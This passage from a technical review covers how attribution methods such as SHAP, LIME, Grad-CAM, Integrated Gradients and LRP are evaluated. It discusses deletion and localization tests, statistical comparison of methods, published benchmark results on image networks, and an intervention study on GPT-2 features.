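Deleting one feature at a time also cannot distinguish these two features from one the model ignores, but a full deletion curve can. With a third, unused feature, ranking both used features first gives an area under the curve of 0.5, and ranking the unused one second gives 0.83. The insertion curve gives 0.83 in both cases, since the first feature already restores the output. ROAR can also miss the importance of these features. If income and guarantor always go together in the data, a newly trained network can use either, and according to the 2018 paper, accuracy may not fall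 until both are removed.

Both answers are valid. An applicant who asks what would happen if she lost her guarantor needs the 0, while the 1/2 divides the credit for the approval fairly.

### Annotations, planted features and random weights

The pointing game counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object a person outlined. It measures agreement with the person's outline, so like other localization tests it can give a low score to a map that is faithful to the model.

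The handling of tied pixels can decide which method scores higher. *Playing the Network Backward* used a library that counts a hit if any of the top-scoring pixels is inside the outline. This favors LIME, which gives the same score to all the pixels in a superpixel, about a thousand of them. On ResNet-50, LIME scored 0.926 and Grad-CAM 0.873. When one of the tied pixels was drawn at random instead, LIME fell to 0.729 and Grad-CAM only to 0.862.

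*XAI-Units* (2025) points out that without known correct scores, most measures can only rank methods against each other. One solution is to plant a feature in the training data so that the correct answer is known. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol that inserts a telltale word into training texts, verifies that the trained model relies on it, and checks whether each method ranks that word near the top. The verification is necessary because a model may ignore a planted feature, in which case a low score for that feature is correct.

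Even a planted test can be circular. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) applied SHAP to a language model's internal features instead of its input words. The test added or removed a phrase that carries a sentence's sentiment, then checked whether features whose activity changed scored higher than features whose activity didn't. Using the original sentence as the baseline input would have given every unchanged feature a score of zero, so SHAP would have passed automatically. Choosing the unchanged features from those with the highest SHAP scores would have made it fail automatically. With both problems fixed, a changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time for additions but only 52% for removals (chance is 50%).

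Randomization checks are less demanding. One check replaces the network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back, and compares the new map with the original. Another trains the network on shuffled labels. The map should change a lot in both checks. A method can pass and still be unfaithful, as Grad-CAM's results showed.

The result also depends on how the maps are compared. After VGG-16 was fully randomized, the edges in LIME's and KernelSHAP's maps still correlated at about 0.86 with those in the original maps, while the pixel rankings correlated at only 0.26 for LIME and 0.08 for KernelSHAP. The superpixel outlines come from the photograph, so they stay the same however the network changes. Comparing one score per superpixel removes their effect. The randomized ResNet-50 no longer responded to the superpixels at all, so both maps were blank. The paper set their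 similarity to 0, which is not evidence in favor of either method.

### Testing the differences

Suppose a new method beats KernelSHAP on a deletion test by an average of 0.02 over 100 images, and the per-image differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10/√100 = 0.01, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0002 to 0.0398 and just excludes zero (p = 0.048).

Pairing makes this possible because some images are easy for every method, and subtracting the two scores for the same image removes that shared variation. If each method's scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, treating them as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 0.028, which is too large for the difference to be detectable.

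But a results table with three comparison methods and four measures makes 12 comparisons. If the methods were all equally good and the comparisons independent, 46% of such tables would have at least one comparison with a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/12 = 0.0042, so 0.048 fails. Holm's correction, which both Patel and *Playing the Network Backward* use, relaxes the threshold after each comparison that passes, but 0.048 would pass only if all 11 others had passed first. With the same average and spread, about 210 images would be enough to pass even the Bonferroni correction.

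If each of 100 images is explained with five seeds, the sample size is still 100. Treating the 500 runs as independent would shrink the standard error to 0.0045 and make a weak result look very strong. Patel first takes the median over seeds for each person, then resamples by person to get intervals. For yes/no measures such as the pointing game, McNemar's test uses only the images where one method hits and the other misses.

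A confidence interval computed over images applies only to the network that was tested. A broader claim requires training several networks and treating each as a single observation. Suppose the new method's advantage on five networks is 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01. The average is again 0.02 and the standard error again 0.01, but with only five values the 95% interval runs from −0.008 to 0.048. When the method under test is random, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* suggests a way to separate variation in the method from variation between trained models. SHAP gives the same explanation every time for a fixed logistic regression, so any differences between SHAP's explanations must come from the models.

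### Reading someone else's results table

- Did every method explain the same output, with the same features and the same replacement for missing ones?
- Does the paper give LIME's distance, width and sample count, KernelSHAP's sample size and Grad-CAM's layer?
- How many model calls and how many configurations did each method get?
- How far do the scores move with a new seed?
- Which target would win this measure by definition, and is it the new method's?
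- How well do a random ranking and a blurred map score?
- Are the intervals for paired differences, how many comparisons does the table contain, and how many networks did the authors train?

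## What the comparisons have found

No attribution method ranks first on every measure in the published benchmarks. Many of the gaps between methods have more to do with the coarseness of the maps, the choice of target or the amount of tuning than with estimation error.

### Eight methods on one image network

*Playing the Network Backward* tests its Routing Game, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), on three image networks. LRP passes the class score back through the network and splits it at each neuron in proportion to what each input contributed. A temperature setting controls how strongly the Routing Game favors the main routes, and at a temperature of 1 the method is the same as one version of LRP.

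The table gives results for ResNet-50 on 565 ImageNet photographs, with 95% intervals. KernelSHAP used about 2,200 samples per image, LIME 1,000, SmoothGrad 50 noisy copies and IG 100 steps. The first column is the share of the map that falls on the outlined object. The last two columns give the average class score as the test deletes the highest-scoring parts of the image, so lower is better. Pixel removal deletes about 520 pixels at a time and stops when a fifth of the image is gone, while patch removal deletes 39-by-39-pixel squares.

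| Method | Share on object | Pointing game | Pixel removal | Patch removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.481 (0.459–0.504) | 0.556 (0.515–0.596) | 5.91 (5.78–6.04) | 5.03 (4.90–5.15) |
| IG | 0.510 (0.488–0.532) | 0.635 (0.596–0.676) | 5.83 (5.69–5.96) | 4.95 (4.82–5.07) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.549 (0.530–0.569) | 0.789 (0.756–0.821) | 5.17 (5.02–5.31) | 4.43 (4.30–4.55) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.664 (0.645–0.683) | 0.873 (0.844–0.899) | 6.15 (6.03–6.26) | 4.34 (4.22–4.47) |
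| LIME | 0.553 (0.533–0.572) | 0.926 (0.903–0.947) | 5.99 (5.88–6.11) | 4.76 (4.63–4.88) |
| KernelSHAP | 0.558 (0.540–0.575) | 0.965 (0.949–0.979) | 5.81 (5.69–5.92) | 4.73 (4.60–4.85) |
| LRP-γ | 0.711 (0.695–0.726) | 0.842 (0.812–0.873) | 4.53 (4.38–4.68) | 3.94 (3.81–4.05) |
| Routing Game | 0.719 (0.701–0.737) | 0.763 (0.727–0.796) | 4.70 (4.55–4.85) | 4.05 (3.93–4.16) |

KernelSHAP and LIME score highest in the pointing game, mostly because of how it scores tied pixels. When the paper averaged every map over 16-by-16-pixel squares, SmoothGrad (0.919) and the Routing Game (0.912) caught up with KernelSHAP (0.912) and passed LIME (0.844). Grad-CAM scored higher than all four (0.959), and the gradient was still last (0.630).

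Grad-CAM has the worst pixel-removal score of the eight methods but the third-best patch-removal score, probably because of the shape of the deleted area. The gradient's top pixels are scattered across the image, and deleting them damages fine patterns everywhere, which can lower the class score even if the ranking is poor. Grad-CAM's top pixels form one solid region, so deleting them leaves the rest of the image intact. Patch removal deletes solid squares for every method, and Grad-CAM, LIME and KernelSHAP all score better than the gradient on it. The benchmark does not include a random ranking of pixels, which would show how much of the drop comes from scattering alone.

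LIME also does slightly worse than the gradient on pixel removal, but the intervals overlap, and the paper tests each method only against the best one. The gap is clear on VGG-16, where LIME scores 12.62 and the gradient 10.96, but it reverses on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, where LIME scores 7.68 and the gradient 8.08. With the same transformer on another dataset, Pascal VOC, the two are nearly level at 3.21 and 3.17. The order of two methods can therefore depend on the network and the images as well as on the measure.

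The Routing Game puts the largest share of its attribution on the object for all three networks. On ResNet-50, its lead over LRP-γ is statistically significant but only 0.008, and it came from choosing among 544 configurations, compared with 30 for LRP-γ. At its default settings, the Routing Game scored 0.693, below LRP-γ. Its lead on the transformer is more convincing, with the tuned version scoring 0.711 against 0.644 for the best other method. That version also led on Pascal VOC (0.459 against 0.413) without further tuning, although the other methods were tuned again.

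That lead came with worse results in the removal tests. Around the chosen settings on the transformer, the share on the object was highest at a temperature of 0.3 (0.723) and fell to 0.461 at a temperature of 1. Pixel-removal results were best at a temperature of 0.7, where the share on the object was only 0.556. Tuning for one measure therefore produces a map that does worse on the other.

### Coarse and detailed maps

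*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) found a similar split with 14 methods and eight datasets. The study scored each method on 256 correctly classified images per dataset, using up to 13 measures, and checked whether it beat a random map. On small grayscale images, most methods beat the random map on nearly every measure. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the three datasets of larger photographs, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did better on some measures, while DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and expected gradients did better on others. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input and passes the difference back to the pixels. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's scores over many baseline inputs to approximate Shapley values.

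Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the split comes from how coarse the maps are. In one test, they paste in a patch designed to change the network's prediction, then measure how well the top-ranked pixels cover it. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP scored clearly higher than the other methods, as one would expect when the target is a single solid region.

Coarseness does not explain all of Grad-CAM's results. In another comparison on ImageNet, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most measures but did much worse on one that deletes whole segments of the image, where a coarse map should have had no disadvantage. LIME and KernelSHAP were competitive with both but took much more computation.

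Even the choice of replacement for deleted pixels can affect the scores. Switching between the average color and random values hardly changed the scores from deleting the top pixels first, which had a correlation of 0.85. For inserting the top pixels first, the correlation was only 0.54. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that users should test methods on their own data and model.

Two other image benchmarks show why a single measure is not enough. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) pastes objects into scenes and trains one network to recognise the object and another to recognise the scene. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the least likely to highlight something irrelevant, but the gradient did poorly on another measure, which gives higher scores when the two networks' maps contrast more. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), which presents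 a benchmark called LATEC, documents gaps and inconsistencies among 18 earlier evaluations. It covers 7,560 combinations of 17 methods, 20 measures and their settings.

### SHAP and direct intervention in a language model

In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared attribution scores with the effects of changing the internal features of GPT-2 Small, an older language model with 124 million parameters. They obtained these features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal activity as a long list of features, few of them active at once. They trained two classifiers, called probes, to predict from the features whether a movie review was positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network.

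The researchers computed attributions for the probes' outputs, then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful". The table gives the rank correlation between the attributions and these shifts. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
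|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, identical to IG here | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural | IG | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural | Gradient × (input − baseline input) | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural | Probe weight | −0.01 | No sign |

Only four of the 11 correlations survived. For the neural probe, the three attribution methods correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. Agreement between SHAP and IG is therefore poor evidence that either identifies the features that matter.

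The failure to predict direction has a simpler explanation for the linear probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed SHAP scores over 2,000 sentences. For a linear model, this average is the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in those sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the two means differ only by sampling noise. The sign of the difference is therefore random, and the average could not have predicted direction, however well SHAP explains single predictions. Features with large weights still tend to have averages of larger absolute value, which may be why the averages partly predicted the size of the effects.

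Scores for single sentences avoid this problem but did not do much better. Among the features active in a sentence, the size of the SHAP score correlated with the effect of removing the feature at 0.20 for the linear probe and 0.08 for the neural one. For direction, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.09.

The mismatch may not be an error in SHAP, because the scores explain the probe's output while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2. A feature can help a probe recognise a positive review without affecting which of two words GPT-2 gives the higher probability. Repeating the interventions on the probe would test whether SHAP's scores are accurate for the probe.

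A second experiment used ten random draws of 20 features, and none of its 150 individual tests was significant after correction. This is weak evidence about whether SHAP works, because with 20 features a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant even without correction. The average correlation over the ten draws was 0.26 for the linear probe, with an interval of 0.15 to 0.38, which agrees with the result for all 116 features.

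### Planted answers and correlated features

Researchers can know which features matter in artificial data, but how they generate the data limits what a benchmark can test. *OpenXAI* (2022) generates independent features so that an accurate model must agree with the explanation built into the data. Its artificial data therefore cannot be used to test how a method handles correlated features.

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) introduced XAI-Bench, which draws features from a normal distribution with an adjustable correlation. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) describes the outcome as a linear, smooth nonlinear or stepwise function of the features. According to *IG2* (2024), one of the benchmark's measures is the correlation between a method's scores and the true Shapley values,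 which can be computed because the distribution is known.

SHAP tends to do well on XAI-Bench when the features are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, SHAPR, an estimator of conditional Shapley values, comes closer than SHAP to the true Shapley values. At 0.99, LIME's performance drops by as much as 90%. The decline with correlation appears for linear regression, decision trees and neural networks.

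Much of this decline may come from a difference between the scores that marginal SHAP estimates and the scores used as the reference. The earlier model uses only income, f = x₁. For an applicant with x = (1, 1), its marginal scores are (1, 0) whatever the correlation r between income and job tenure, while its conditional scores are (1 − r/2, r/2). If a benchmark uses the conditional scores as its reference, as SHAPR's advantage suggests, exact marginal SHAP has a squared error of r²/2, which more samples cannot reduce. This error is 0 for independent features, 0.125 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.49 at 0.99. Sarpong and Commey note that marginal and conditional SHAP can differ by an arbitrary factor when features are perfectly correlated.

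Tabular LIME has the same problem because it draws each feature separately. For a given model and set of bins, its limit does not depend on how the features are correlated. The gap between its scores and a conditional reference can therefore widen as the correlation grows, even when the scores have fully converged.

This also helps explain a result in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026), where SHAP and LIME continued to agree closely as the correlation rose. Both methods fill in each feature without regard to the others, so they can agree and still miss the conditional target. Another test in the paper used three blocks of correlated features with signals of different strength, and SHAP ranked the blocks correctly once the scores were averaged within each block. When features are nearly interchangeable, scoring the group is therefore safer than ranking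 its members.

Retraining makes this worse, because a model can rely on either of two nearly identical features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that in 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining with a new random seed could change which feature SHAP ranked highest. It also proves that when features are correlated, no method can rank all of them while both reflecting each model and giving the same ranking after retraining. Averaging over many models gives stable scores but leaves interchangeable features tied.

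Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) used XAI-Bench to compare five methods and found that correlation affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did. MAPLE, which fits a local linear model to real training examples, beat the Shapley-based methods when correlation was high. Performance also fell as the number of features grew, especially for LIME, and exact methods became infeasible beyond ten features.

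More samples may help when there are many features, but not when features are correlated. Suppose the output is a sum of d functions, one for each feature, with similar variation in each. When tabular LIME estimates one feature's score, the variation from the other features that its bins do not capture acts as noise. The variance of that noise grows in proportion to d, so keeping the same standard error takes about twice as many samples for 40 features as for 20. A benchmark that gives LIME 5,000 samples in both cases will show a decline that comes partly from the fixed number of samples.

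### Convergence proofs and benchmark scores

A benchmark rewards scores close to some vector t, which depends on the measure and may differ from the method's target φ. If the estimate φ̂ is unbiased, its expected squared distance from t has two parts:

E‖φ̂ − t‖² = E‖φ̂ − φ‖² + ‖φ − t‖²

More samples reduce only the first part, the sampling error. In the earlier example, where either a high income or a guarantor is enough, the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2), but (0, 0) scores best on a test that deletes one feature at a time. With m random orders, permutation sampling has an expected squared distance of 0.5/m + 0.5 from (0, 0). Going from 10 orders to 1,000 reduces this from 0.55 to 0.5005, while reporting zeros without running the model gives a distance of 0.

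Estimator tests measure the first part, and the tests on tree models showed that the theory has practical value there. The benchmarks of faithfulness and localization have not shown a similar benefit.

Neither the plain gradient nor Grad-CAM has sampling or quadrature error, yet on ResNet-50 the gradient came last in the pointing game and Grad-CAM came third. SmoothGrad, which does have sampling error, beat the plain gradient on every measure in the table because it estimates a different quantity. *Playing the Network Backward* tested the effect of numerical error more directly by running IG with 20, 50, 100 and 300 steps on 50 images. On VGG-16, 20 steps did best on all three removal measures. On the 565 test images for ResNet-50, the pixel removal score was almost the same with 50 steps (5.82) as with 100 (5.83).

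A method with stronger theory behind the quantity it estimates does not always score better. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepSHAP image by image with DeepLIFT, which needs less computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60% to 80% of images for most measures. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, and on MNIST DeepLIFT scored better on a majority of images for almost every measure.

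In Cai's tests, ShapleyCAM's second-derivative correction barely raised the combined score, while replacing Grad-CAM's channel weights with random ones on ResNet-50 lowered it from 78.64 to 48.77. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ scored 79.01 and HiResCAM 78.39, even though HiResCAM left blank the strip of the image that the masked VGG16 could not see and Grad-CAM++ did not. Part of the combined score rewards maps that change little when the method runs again on the highlighted region, and on that part Grad-CAM++ scored 96 and HiResCAM 90.

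Causal Integrated Gradients did much better than ordinary Integrated Gradients in simulations, although it has no proof that its limit is a causal effect. In the GPT-2 study, SHAP was exact for the linear probe, given its background sentences, so too few samples cannot explain its weak correlation with the measured effects.

A user can check whether sampling error is affecting a method's benchmark score by rerunning the method with four times as many samples, which typically halves that error. If the score improves, the first run had too few samples. If the attributions become more stable between seeds but the score stays the same, more samples are unlikely to help, and the target or the measure is the next thing to check.
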